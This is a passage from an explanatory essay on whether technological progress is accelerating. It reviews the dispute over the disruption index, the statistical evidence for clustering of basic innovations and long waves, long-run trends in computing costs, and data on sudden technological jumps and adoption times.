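Many of these perfect scores come from incomplete records. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of papers and patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They found references in the original documents for 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents. As records improved over time, the share of false perfect scores fell, which pulled the average down. These false scores also cast doubt on the steady count of highly disruptive works, which includes them.

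Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). They had used a commercial database called Web of Science, while Holst and colleagues took their sample from a free one, SciSciNet. Of the 48 sampled papers in both databases, 45 had proper reference lists in Web of Science, and Park and colleagues had already excluded the other three. They also found that a fifth of the critics' matched sample wasn't research. That fifth included editorials, obituaries, children's books and 456 *For Dummies* guides.

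They added that some important papers really do cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper on quantum entanglement by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, so removing every paper without references could remove real breakthroughs.

Park and colleagues then used their critics' statistical model, which separates works with no recorded references from the rest. They still found a statistically significant decline of 0.082 points for papers between 1945 and 2010 and 0.155 points for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that 0.082 is about the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

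But the original falls, 0.48 points in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, were about five times as large as the adjusted fall for papers. The comparison isn't exact, because the model adjusts for other changes too, but it suggests that both sides are partly right, since most of the drop in the 2023 graph disappears but a smaller decline remains. A shift of 0.082 would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile, but only because most papers score so close to zero.

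The two groups also disagree about what would happen if researchers cited papers at random. Both shuffled the citations by computer, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that the average score still fell, which suggests that the decline doesn't reflect how researchers choose what to cite. Park and colleagues objected that the shuffle preserves R, the number of papers that cite only the references. When they used a version of the index without R, the score fell in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data. However, shuffling pushes this version close to 1 in every year, so the flat result is weak evidence about the real decline.

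Nature published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then, the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Their university, VUB, still announced that almost the whole decline disappears after correction, but Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said in the announcement that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, where Park works, announced that the decline remains large. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026), who study science itself, blamed part of the confusion on Web of Science, because Park and colleagues weren't allowed to share its data. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still not fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging.

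### Citation inflation

The index would have another problem even if reference lists were complete. Researchers publish more papers each year and cite more works in each one. A paper's references therefore attract more citations from works that don't cite the paper itself, which raises R. In the last row of the table above, the score drops from 0.3 to 0.1 even though the same papers cite the new work. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that this alone can explain why the index drifts toward zero.

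The arithmetic is clearer if we separate R from the rest of the formula:

CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] × 1 / (1 + R / (F + B))

The first part always lies between −1 and 1, but R can grow without limit, so the second part can shrink close to zero. Compared with the score when R is zero, the score is half as large if R equals F + B, and a tenth as large if R is nine times F + B.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, reanalysed the trend to account for this inflation and, according to The Economist, found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues replied that a separate analysis of 114 million papers had adjusted for citation inflation and still found a decline. Their version of the index without R also avoids this bias. But *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded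 by shifts* (2024) argues that even this version is biased, because self-citation and journals' efforts to raise their citation counts increase B.

Some critics reject the index altogether. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) responded to a *Science* article about ageing researchers with a paper titled *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) argues more narrowly that we can't tell how much of any version of the index is noise without knowing which citations reflect real intellectual influence.

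### Newer measures and measures from text

The wording of papers offers a check on the citation results because it doesn't depend on reference lists. In their 2023 article, Park and colleagues divided the number of different words in paper titles by the total number of words. This ratio fell by 76 to 88 percent between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" also became less common as verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" became more common.

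The fall in the word ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratio tends to fall whenever there is more text. A thousand titles might contain 2,000 different words, but a million titles won't contain two million. The change in verbs doesn't have this problem, though it could also come from a fashion in how scientists write titles.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, listed 105 studies of the question. They report that most found a decline, including studies of products, legal cases, music and visual art. Some of the studies used text, and others used embeddings, which represent sounds or images as lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. The exceptions included rebounds in some fields. In their reply to Holst and colleagues, Park and colleagues mention studies that found rising disruptiveness in artificial intelligence and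 fetal surgery.

Many of the hundred studies use the same databases and similar measures, so they are not independent enough to settle the matter. Park, Leahey and Funk, whose finding is in dispute, are also three of the inventory's five authors. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) tested several alternative citation measures on physics papers and found that most also declined, even though they could rate individual papers differently from the CD index. It attributes the shared decline to changes in the citation network as a whole. Studies that don't use citations are therefore better evidence of a decline, although they too have to allow for growth in the amount of material.

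Other recent work has changed the measure so that it no longer shows a trend. For its main analyses, *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) leaves out papers with no references and ranks the rest against papers from the same year. This is a sensible way to find the most disruptive papers of 1990, but the average rank is the same every year, so the ranks can't show whether papers from 1990 were more disruptive than papers from 1950.

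A measure of "persistent disruption" tracks whether a disruptive paper is later displaced in turn. A study published in October 2026 applied it to over 11 million papers by scientists with careers of more than 40 years. As 王 (2026) reports in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, the chance of writing a persistently disruptive paper rose from about 1 percent at the start of a career to 2.2 percent after 40 years. Sam Arts, a researcher at KU Leuven, cautioned that a paper's survival in a citation network isn't the same as the lasting influence of its ideas. The measure might help separate breakthroughs from passing fashions, but it makes recognition lag worse, because no one can tell whether a paper lasts until later researchers have had time to displace it.

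### What patents and papers leave out

Many breakthroughs never become patents. Nobody patented the World Wide Web, the last milestone on Kurzweil's list, and scientific theories can't be patented. Such advances affect the patent index only when inventors patent something that uses them. Dimitris Papanikolaou, one of the index's creators, acknowledges in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* (2019) that inventors don't patent everything, so the index, like a raw patent count, also moves when their reasons for patenting change.

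Papanikolaou also notes that changes in patent law affect how many patents the office issues, which is one reason his team didn't simply count them. Weighting patents by their text gives less weight to the many trivial ones, but it can't add inventions that the law once excluded. If courts or lawmakers open a field to patents, inventors there will suddenly file many similar documents. The first few will look like breakthroughs because they resemble many later patents but no earlier ones, even if engineers had used the same methods for years.

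The index also covers only US patents, so it misses British or German inventions that were never patented in the United States. If foreign inventors file there more often than they used to, the count rises even if the world is no more inventive.

US patent records from before 1840 are sparse. The United States granted its first patent in 1790, but a fire destroyed all but 2,845 of the patents granted before the Patent Act of 1836. The index therefore starts in 1840, after the steam engine and the mechanical spinning of cotton, and can't be used to compare breakthroughs in the nineteenth century with those in the eighteenth. Park and colleagues' series doesn't start until 1945.

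## Whether breakthroughs come in clusters

The breakthrough patents that Kelly and colleagues identified come in three waves, a pattern economists were looking for long before computers could analyze the text of patents. If breakthroughs come in waves, anyone who measures from a quiet decade to a busy one will find an acceleration that they would not find in a longer record. But a decade can also be busy by chance, so we first need to know how uneven the record would be by chance alone.

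### How uneven chance is

If breakthroughs happen independently of one another, at a steady average of one a year, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. About 37 percent of years have no breakthrough, another 37 percent have one, and 8 percent have three or more.

If breakthroughs fall at random and average ten per decade, about 8 percent of decades will have 15 or more. The chance that a century contains at least one such decade is about 58 percent, or about 80 percent if the ten years can start on any date instead of only in 1810, 1820 and so on. Most centuries will therefore contain a "golden decade" that needs no explanation beyond chance. Chance also produces differences between whole centuries. If 50 breakthroughs fall at random over two centuries, one century will get 30 or more of them about one time in five.

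A cluster has to mean more bunching than chance would produce. (In Modis's histogram, a cluster is instead a group of entries from different lists with similar dates.) The usual test compares the variance of the yearly counts with their mean. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, and a variance above the mean is called overdispersion.

If a coin toss each year decides whether the average rate is 0.5 or 1.5 breakthroughs, the mean is still one a year, but the variance is 1.25, and the share of decades with 15 or more breakthroughs rises from 8 to 11 percent. If the rate is instead 0.5 throughout one century and 1.5 throughout the next, the variance over the two centuries is also 1.25, but it comes from a rising trend, so a test for clusters has to remove the trend first.

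### Schumpeter, Mensch, Freeman and Kleinknecht

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Business Cycles* (1939) that industrial economies grow in waves of about 50 years, often called Kondratieff waves after the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff. In his account, radical innovations start new industries in each wave and growth speeds up, then slows as their possibilities run out. He dated the first wave to 1787–1842, the second, the railway wave, to 1843–1897, and the start of the third to 1898.

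In a review the next year, the economist Simon Kuznets objected that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations cluster nor explained why they should. Silverberg (2003) argues in *Long Waves* that Schumpeter made a narrower claim, that one radical innovation draws a swarm of imitators and improvers, as the car did. This doesn't imply that unrelated innovations, such as nylon and radar, should arrive together. Schumpeter also wrote that nothing in his model required waves of a fixed length, though he used fixed lengths in the rest of his book.

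The German economist Gerhard Mensch made the stronger claim in 1975. He argued that in good times companies can keep making money from existing technology, so they neglect risky new ideas. In a depression, in his account, profits fall until companies have no better option than to try those ideas. Mensch called the results "basic innovations", meaning ones that start new industries, and placed the clusters in the depressed 1880s and 1930s. His *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935* (1980) attributes the stagnation before the second cluster to too many innovations that cut costs and too few that expanded the economy.

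Christopher Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete disputed this "depression trigger". They pointed out that Mensch had taken his twentieth-century cases from a book that was not meant as a representative sample and dealt mostly with inventions rather than their first commercial use. They thought basic innovations appeared throughout a wave, especially early in the upswing, and that new science and changes in institutions could explain the clusters. They also thought the effect on the economy depended on when a group of related technologies spread, which could be many years after their launch.

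Alfred Kleinknecht kept Mensch's claim that depressions trigger innovation but dropped his narrow clusters. In *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, Kleinknecht (1987) describes two broad waves of innovation, 1881–1901 and 1927–1962, each starting about 12 years before the economy picked up. These broad waves make the claim harder to defend, because only 24 of their 55 years fall in the periods he dates as economically weak, 1873–1893 and 1913–1939.

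Evidence for clusters has to come from the dates of innovations, because waves in the economy can arise without clusters. Silverberg and a colleague, Doris Lehnert, built a model economy in which innovations arrived at random at a constant rate. Companies invested in each new technology according to its profits, and output still rose and fell over periods of about 40 to 60 years.

### The lists behind the waves

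Most of these dates come from three lists. Mensch's list had 133 basic innovations, and the Dutch economist Jaap van Duijn's had 158. Haustein and Neuwirth (1982) published the third in *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*, and Kleinknecht took 170 innovations from it. That list includes 90 entries that Mensch had used, so the lists are not independent.

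Haustein and Neuwirth's full list of 182 entries has the problems common to all such lists. Baking powder and the zip fastener appear alongside the steam engine and the nuclear power station. The transistor, integrated circuits and two techniques for making semiconductors are separate entries, and splitting one development into several entries can create a cluster. To allow for unequal importance, Haustein and Neuwirth scored each entry on two seven-step scales, with the top combination counting 100 times as much as the bottom one. They admitted that entries were often hard to place.

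They then searched their data for regular cycles and found no dominant 50-year cycle in any single series, whether innovations, inventions, patents, energy use or industrial production. A cycle of that length appeared only weakly, and only when they compared one series with another. They doubted Mensch's regular pattern, whose dates are also uncertain. They list 1925–1939 as a period when Mensch found a shortage of basic innovations, but his own 1980 summary puts a burst in the 1930s.

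Kleinknecht found more support for clustering by comparing average rates before and after his turning points. On Haustein and Neuwirth's list, the rate rose from 0.86 innovations a year in 1861–1881 to 1.76 in 1881–1901, fell to 0.81 in 1901–1927 and rose to 1.44 in 1927–1962. If he had chosen these periods without looking at the data, chance would produce a change as large as any one of these at most about 2 percent of the time.

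The weak point is how the periods are chosen. The economist Solomos Solomou tested van Duijn's list using Mensch's periods and found only random variation. Kleinknecht replied that the periods were wrong, because van Duijn's data showed broad waves. He set his own periods 12 years ahead of the economic ones, and reported that 10 or 15 years gave much the same result. But as Silverberg and Lehnert argued, periods chosen this way may pick out random runs of good and bad years, just as a free choice of starting date raised the chance of a golden decade from 58 to 80 percent. Silverberg also objects that Solomou and Kleinknecht used tests designed for normally distributed data instead of Poisson counts. With twenty or more years in each period, the choice of test probably matters less than the choice of dates.

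Kleinknecht also combined the three lists into a "supersample", in which an innovation counts once for every list that includes it. This gives the most weight to the innovations that the lists agree on, but it exaggerates clusters. If we count every event in a random series three times, the mean triples and the variance grows ninefold, so the series looks strongly overdispersed.

Kleinknecht's best independent evidence is a set of about 1,000 breakthrough patents, mostly from the British Patent Office, that Baker compiled for 363 items from the addressograph to the zip fastener. In the patents for new products, Kleinknecht found significant changes at the same dates after 1881, though the waves were less pronounced. He found little sign of waves before the mid-nineteenth century in any of the data.

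### Three meanings of a cluster

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) set out to test whether innovations cluster without choosing periods in advance. They merged Haustein and Neuwirth's list of innovations with van Duijn's, counted each innovation once and used the earlier date when the lists disagreed. This gave them a count for each year from 1764 to 1976, ranging from zero to eight.

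They used Poisson regression, which fits a smooth curve to the expected number of innovations per year and treats the actual number as a random draw around it. In its simplest form the expected number is

μ = exp(a + bt)

where t is the year and b is the growth rate. Adding a term in t² lets the growth rate change over time. They compared this with a negative binomial model, in which the expected number itself also varies at random from year to year, as in the coin-tossing example. The variance is then larger than the mean even after the model has allowed for the trend.

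Silverberg and Verspagen defined clustering in several ways, from weak to strong. The tests that Silverberg describes amount to three questions:

| Meaning of "cluster" | What it would look like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overdispersion | Good and bad years differ more than chance allows | Supported |
| Persistence | A good year makes the following years better too | Not supported |
| Periodicity | Good periods return at regular intervals | Not supported |

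The evidence supports only the weakest version of the claim that breakthroughs cluster, which is that innovations are somewhat more bunched than independent events would be. A burst does not help to predict when the next one will come. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that writers who attribute long economic waves to clusters of basic innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

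A negative result from 213 yearly counts, many of them zero or one, can't rule out weak persistence. The list makers may also have created some of the overdispersion by splitting one breakthrough into several or by remembering famous periods better. If the overdispersion is real, *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, by Silverberg and Verspagen, offers a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on depressions. It treats technologies as neighbouring sites on a grid. A breakthrough at one site can open a path to others that inventors couldn't reach before, so some advances come in bursts. The most radical innovations are the most clustered in this model, which is consistent with patent counts being much smoother than lists of breakthroughs.

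### How fast the rate rises

These tests also estimate the acceleration. Silverberg and Lehnert found a highly significant upward trend in the number of innovations per year, which grew by 0.5 to 1 percent a year, depending on the series. At that pace the rate doubles every 70 to 140 years, so each century brings about 1.6 to 2.7 times as many basic innovations as the one before. The count in Huebner's much longer chronology rose by a factor of 1.8 from the nineteenth century to the twentieth, which is within this range.

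The lists do show acceleration, but much more slowly than Kurzweil's 7 percent a year. In *Cycles in basic innovations*, de Groot and Franses (2005) fitted a trend to the merged series. It rises from about one basic innovation every three years in 1764 to nearly three a year in 1976, a ninefold increase. At Kurzweil's rate, which doubles about every ten years, the increase over the same period would have been more than two millionfold.

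World population also grew by about 0.8 percent a year over those two centuries, which could account for most or all of the rise even before adjusting for recency bias.

Silverberg and Verspagen found that a curved trend fitted better than a constant growth rate, which could mean that growth was speeding up or slowing down. Elsewhere they describe the rise as nearly exponential over several centuries, so the growth rate probably changed much less than in Korotayev's hyperbolic curve for milestones.

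### Five cycles in 213 years

De Groot and Franses used the merged series to look for regular cycles. They fitted the trend together with one cycle at a time, trying every length from 1 to 66 years, and kept the five lengths that stood out. They then fitted all five together. The p-value is the probability of getting a cycle at least this strong by chance if none existed:

| Length of cycle | Repeats in 213 years | p-value |
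|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 43 | 0.008 |
| 13 years | 16 | 0.112 |
| 24 years | 9 | 0.005 |
| 34 years | 6 | 0.341 |
| 61 years | 3.5 | 0.0001 |

They concluded that all five cycles exist. But the p-values for the 13-year and 34-year cycles are far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the other three are too low because they don't account for how many cycle lengths were tried. Among 66 lengths, some will fit well by luck. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by 66, which gives 0.54 for the 5-year cycle, 0.30 for the 24-year cycle and 0.007 for the 61-year cycle. Only the 61-year cycle remains below 0.05, though the correction is rather strict because tests of similar lengths, such as 60 and 61 years, are hardly separate attempts.

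The longest cycle repeats only 3.5 times in the 213-year series, fewer than any other. A 55-year cycle would repeat 3.9 times, too small a difference to tell the two apart. Silverberg says that identifying a 50-year cycle takes at least 100 to 200 years of data, and this series is barely longer than that. The model also assumes a constant growth rate, so what looks like a long cycle may be the curve that Silverberg and Verspagen found in the trend. The model doesn't allow for overdispersion either, and that omission lowers the p-values further. The series is perhaps long enough to identify one long swing, but not to establish its exact length or whether it will return.

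De Groot and Franses noticed that their lengths were close to the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it (5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55). They wanted more evidence before drawing any conclusion from this. Every length from 2 to 66 years is within about 30 percent of a Fibonacci number, so near matches are easy to find.

De Groot and Franses's comparison of innovation with the economy also raises a problem for Mensch's theory. The five cycles together peak in 1883–1886 and 1934–1936, near the low points of the long economic waves, as his theory predicts. But in the first half of the series, low points in innovation coincide with low points in the economy. Because there are only about two waves per century, they said they couldn't tell which pattern would continue.

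The wave theorists made one prediction that turned out fairly well. Haustein and Neuwirth expected innovation to peak around 1985, and Kleinknecht expected an upsurge in the 1980s and 1990s. The latest wave of breakthrough patents began around 1985. However, Haustein and Neuwirth based their forecast partly on microelectronics and telecommunications, which were already growing quickly, so it didn't depend on a 50-year cycle.

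### Where a trend starts and ends

Uneven progress can mislead a forecaster even if the waves are random. The following growth rates use Kleinknecht's averages from Haustein and Neuwirth's list, measured between the midpoints of the periods:

| Start | End | Innovations per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 (low) | 1881–1901 (high) | 0.86 to 1.76 | +3.7% |
| 1881–1901 (high) | 1901–1927 (low) | 1.76 to 0.81 | −3.3% |
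| 1901–1927 (low) | 1927–1962 (high) | 0.81 to 1.44 | +1.9% |
| 1861–1881 (low) | 1901–1927 (low) | 0.86 to 0.81 | −0.1% |
| 1881–1901 (high) | 1927–1962 (high) | 1.76 to 1.44 | −0.4% |

Innovation seems to double every 19 years in the late nineteenth century and every 37 years in the early twentieth if we measure from a low period to a high one. It doesn't grow at all if we measure from low to low or from high to high. Kleinknecht chose these periods to bring out the contrast, so the swings are probably exaggerated, but every row comes from the same list.

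Someone who made this count in 1901 and extended the first row would have expected about 27 basic innovations a year by 1967. The list has 1.3 a year for 1962–1972. Haustein and Neuwirth published only ten years later, so they may have missed some innovations whose importance was not yet recognized, but they would have had to miss 95 percent of them for the forecast to be right. Wallace published *The Wonderful Century* in 1898, near the end of the first high period.

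The error shrinks as the record gets longer. If the rate at a peak is twice the rate at a trough, measuring from trough to peak adds about 2.3 percentage points to measured yearly growth over 30 years, 0.7 over a century and 0.35 over two centuries. The underlying trend is only 0.5 to 1 percent a year, so even over a century, the choice of dates can double the measured trend or make it disappear. Comparing one peak with another would avoid the problem, but the bursts come at irregular intervals, so nobody can tell during a busy decade whether it is the peak.

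Waves of this size could not produce Kurzweil's ten-year doubling for long. Sustaining it for a century would require a peak rate about a thousand times the trough rate. But an ordinary twofold swing could produce a doubling over a single decade, so a doubling between the 2010s and the 2020s would be weak evidence that the rate will keep doubling.

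## How fast technologies improve and spread

Instead of counting breakthroughs, researchers can track a single quantity for decades, such as the cost of a calculation or of an hour of lamplight. The unit stays the same, so nobody has to judge which inventions mattered more.

But the curves for different technologies have no common scale. Batteries and computer chips could both become a hundred times cheaper without changing the world equally. Someone also has to choose which technologies to follow, and the best-known charts show the ones that improved fastest.

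### Two records of computing

Kurzweil built his chart from 49 famous calculators and computers, starting with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. For each one, he worked out how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

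The machines use five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. In his account, each kind follows an S-curve, but engineers switch to a new kind when the old one levels off, so the series as a whole keeps speeding up. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth kind. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional chips or some other design would take over.

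The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered data on 253 devices. His unit is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion. The table converts his growth rates, which compare the median machine of each period with that of the next, into halving times:

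| From | To | Cost halved every |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 1900–1939 | 63 years |
| 1900–1939 | 1940s | 13 years |
| 1940s | 1950s | 1.8 years |
| 1950s | 1960s | 1.6 years |
| 1960s | 1970s | 2.2 years |
| 1970s | 1980s | 2.4 years |
| 1980s | 1990s | 0.9 years |
| 1990s | 2000–2006 | 1.1 years |

Unlike Kurzweil's, these halving times don't shrink steadily. Before the 1940s, computing improved by about 3 percent a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. The rate then jumped, in 1944 by his statistical test, although the test can't rule out the years on either side. Progress slowed somewhat in the 1970s and sped up again in the 1990s.

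Kurzweil's three-year doubling between 1910 and 1950 may partly come from averaging a slow period with the fast one that followed, though he and Nordhaus also chose different machines. Kurzweil published his chart in 2001, at the end of the fastest period in Nordhaus's table. The same chart drawn in the mid-1980s would have shown improvement in computing slowing for two decades.

Even the unit of computing performance isn't quite fixed. Nordhaus used the time a machine takes to add for devices before about 1944, counts of instructions for later ones, and then standard sets of tasks that include chess and face recognition. He had to link these measures, and he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size could shift the early halving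 times considerably, but it couldn't produce the break in the 1940s.

Nordhaus measured the price of light in a 1996 study. Buying the same amount of light took more than five hours of work with candles in 1800 and less than half a second with a fluorescent lamp in 1992. Relative to wages, the price of light halved about every twelve years. The price of computing, also relative to wages, halved about every three and a half years between 1850 and 2006.

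### Is information technology faster than exponential?

In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested whether information technology has improved at a constant rate or an increasing one. They examined six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant growth rate, but they could not reject a doubling time that shrank over the period.

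This supports Kurzweil's claim that growth rates in information technology rose over the long run. It doesn't show that they rose smoothly, because a series with one sudden break, like Nordhaus's, would also fail a test for constant growth. This matters for forecasting because we might expect a steadily rising growth rate to keep rising, but would expect one that jumped once to stay at its new level.

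A rising growth rate can also come from rising production. According to Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied the cost of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. As a formula,

cost = a × (total units made)^(−b)

where a and b are constants. If the total grows exponentially at rate g, cost falls exponentially at rate bg, so the data can't distinguish Wright's law from a simple trend over time. But if production starts growing faster, so does the fall in cost.

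Suppose each doubling of the total number of units produced cuts the cost per unit by 20 percent. If that total grows by 10 percent a year, cost falls by 3 percent a year. Raising the growth rate to 40 percent makes cost fall by 10 percent a year, even though engineers learn no more from each doubling. The yearly percentage drop in cost keeps getting larger only while the growth rate keeps rising, which no industry can sustain forever.

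The evidence on how much production matters is mixed. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of American military production in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and a separate trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. It also cites earlier work by Magee, which found that performance could improve exponentially even when the number of patents in a field did not grow exponentially.

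### Computing since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They measured the cost of computation on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and on GPUs, graphics processors that also suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Converted from logarithms, their estimates are:

| Period | Yearly fall in cost, CPUs | Halving time | Yearly fall in cost, GPUs | Halving time |
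|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 years | no data | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 years | 28% (from 2006) | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | 17% | 3.7 years |

The CPU figures are averages of four benchmarks, or standard performance tests. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown mainly to the mid-2010s, but in their CPU figures the logarithmic growth rate had already halved after 2005.

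Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power per square millimetre of chip. After that, heat kept them from making a single processor much faster, so they put several processors on each chip. This helps only with tasks that a program can divide into parts.

Prices also depend on more than technology. The cost of computation rose by about 15 percent a year after 2015 on one of the four CPU benchmarks, which measures how fast a machine finishes a single scientific task. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic may have contributed.

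Computing's growth rate has therefore fallen since 2000, while Kurzweil's model requires it to rise. In 2001 he published a formula that matched his data for the twentieth century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula's doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2022. It gives an improvement of about 56,000-fold between 2006 and 2022. Coyle and Hampton's rates for GPUs, the faster of the two kinds of chip, give an improvement of about 70-fold over the same period.

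Kurzweil assumed that later computers would mostly do the simpler calculations that neural networks need, at no more than a hundredth of the usual cost. But even if we count a further hundredfold gain for GPUs, they improved only about 7,000-fold. Improvement slowed even though the chip industry employs far more researchers than it did in the 1970s.

Coyle and Hampton still think official statistics understate progress, because until 2015 the US price index for chips fell much more slowly than their own measure. The result also depends on how much of the world's computing moved to GPUs. If GPUs made up 1 percent of use in 2006 and their share grew by 30 percent a year, the combined cost fell by about 17 percent a year after 2015. If their share grew by 10 percent a year, the cost fell by only about 4 percent a year. Both declines are slower than the 36 percent a year of 2000–2005.

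### How typical is computing?

Kurzweil says his law applies to all of technology, but that it "can be measured with remarkable precision in information based technologies". His other examples are DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications, the Internet and miniaturisation. To tell whether these are typical, we need improvement rates for technologies that nobody chose for their speed.

Singh and colleagues estimated such rates for nearly every kind of technology patented in the US. They sorted 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 fields, each defined by one purpose and one body of knowledge. Researchers had already measured performance over several decades for about 30 technologies, which covered less than 15 percent of patents. Among these, technologies improved faster when their patents were more central to the patent citation network. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to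 estimate the rates in the other fields.

The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 percent a year, for software that manages computer networks. Performance takes about 37 years to double at the slowest rate and more than triples every year at the fastest. Most of the fastest-improving fields are software.

These rates are predicted rather than measured, and the fastest are the hardest to check. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in software or clinical medicine, so the relationship used to predict the rates comes from other kinds of technology. The wide spread across fields is probably more reliable than the exact figure for any one field.

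Each technology with measurements improved at a roughly constant percentage per year, with random ups and downs. A rate that changed over 150 years can look constant over three or four decades, so this result does not necessarily contradict the findings of Nagy and his colleagues.

Even if every technology improves at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of their average performance can rise. Suppose two technologies both start at a level of 100, and one grows by 2 percent a year and the other by 40 percent. Their average grows by 21 percent in the first year but by 38 percent a year after a decade, because by then the faster one accounts for nearly all of it. Such an average means little, though, because technologies as different as computing and hair removal aren't measured in comparable units.

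### Sudden jumps

Smooth curves can hide single inventions that jump far ahead of a trend. AI Impacts (2015), a research project, collected historical examples to learn whether AI might advance in such a jump, and updated the collection until 2021. Its researchers fitted a trend to past records and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record equaled. For example, airspeed records had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat the trend by about 300 miles per hour in 1956, a jump of 19 years.

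A study of 38 measures found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was worth 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a message. Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

Such figures are large partly because earlier progress was so slow. They also depend on which trend is used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. A hyperbolic curve rises rapidly near its end, so it would have reached the ship's size much sooner.

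AI Impacts reports five jumps of more than a century of progress between 1918 and 1957: a German long-range gun, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the V-2 rocket, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Four are weapons, and the plane that made the flight was a bomber. Only one dated jump of this size came later, a superconductor discovered in 1987 that equalled 140 years of progress in operating temperature. Earlier ones include two balloon flights, in 1784 and 1803, and a second Atlantic cable, in 1866.

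War may have brought the twentieth-century jumps closer together, but so may the choice of measures. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and several of their measures concern altitude, explosives or crossing the Atlantic. They regard the frequencies they found as a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar technologies. Even so, jumps on the list do not appear to have become more common since the 1950s, although we would expect them to if breakthroughs arrived at an exponentially rising rate.

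The jumps are also mostly in features of a product, such as a ship's size, rather than in what people want from it. Of the 16 measures of product features, 13 had at least one jump of more than ten years. Of the six measures closer to overall performance, two had such a jump, and neither had a jump of a century. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in reducing American deaths from syphilis. Nuclear weapons gave far more explosive energy for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they gave more for the money.

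Some inventions sped up later progress. Book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour each year after them. These examples fit steady acceleration less well than they fit Nordhaus's account of computing, in which a technology starts to improve faster when a new method is introduced.

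### Years to mass use

A better machine changes little until people use it, so forecasters also measure how long new technologies take to spread. A chart in *The Singularity Is Near* shows how many years passed before a quarter of Americans used each invention. The telephone took 35 years from 1876, the personal computer 16 years from 1975, and the World Wide Web seven years from 1991.

From the telephone to the Web, the time a new technology took to reach a quarter of Americans fell by a factor of five in 115 years, so it halved about every 50 years. That is a large change, but much slower than the halving every decade that Kurzweil's theory requires. At that rate, the Web would have reached a quarter of Americans in less than five days.

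Even the fivefold fall depends on which starting dates we choose. Nordhaus notes that historians date the personal computer from the Simon in 1950, the Apple I in 1976 or the IBM PC in 1981. By Kurzweil's figures, a quarter of Americans used one by 1991, so reaching that share took 41, 15 or 10 years. The Web seems to have spread quickly if we start in 1991, and much more slowly if we start with the computer networks of the late 1960s that made it possible.

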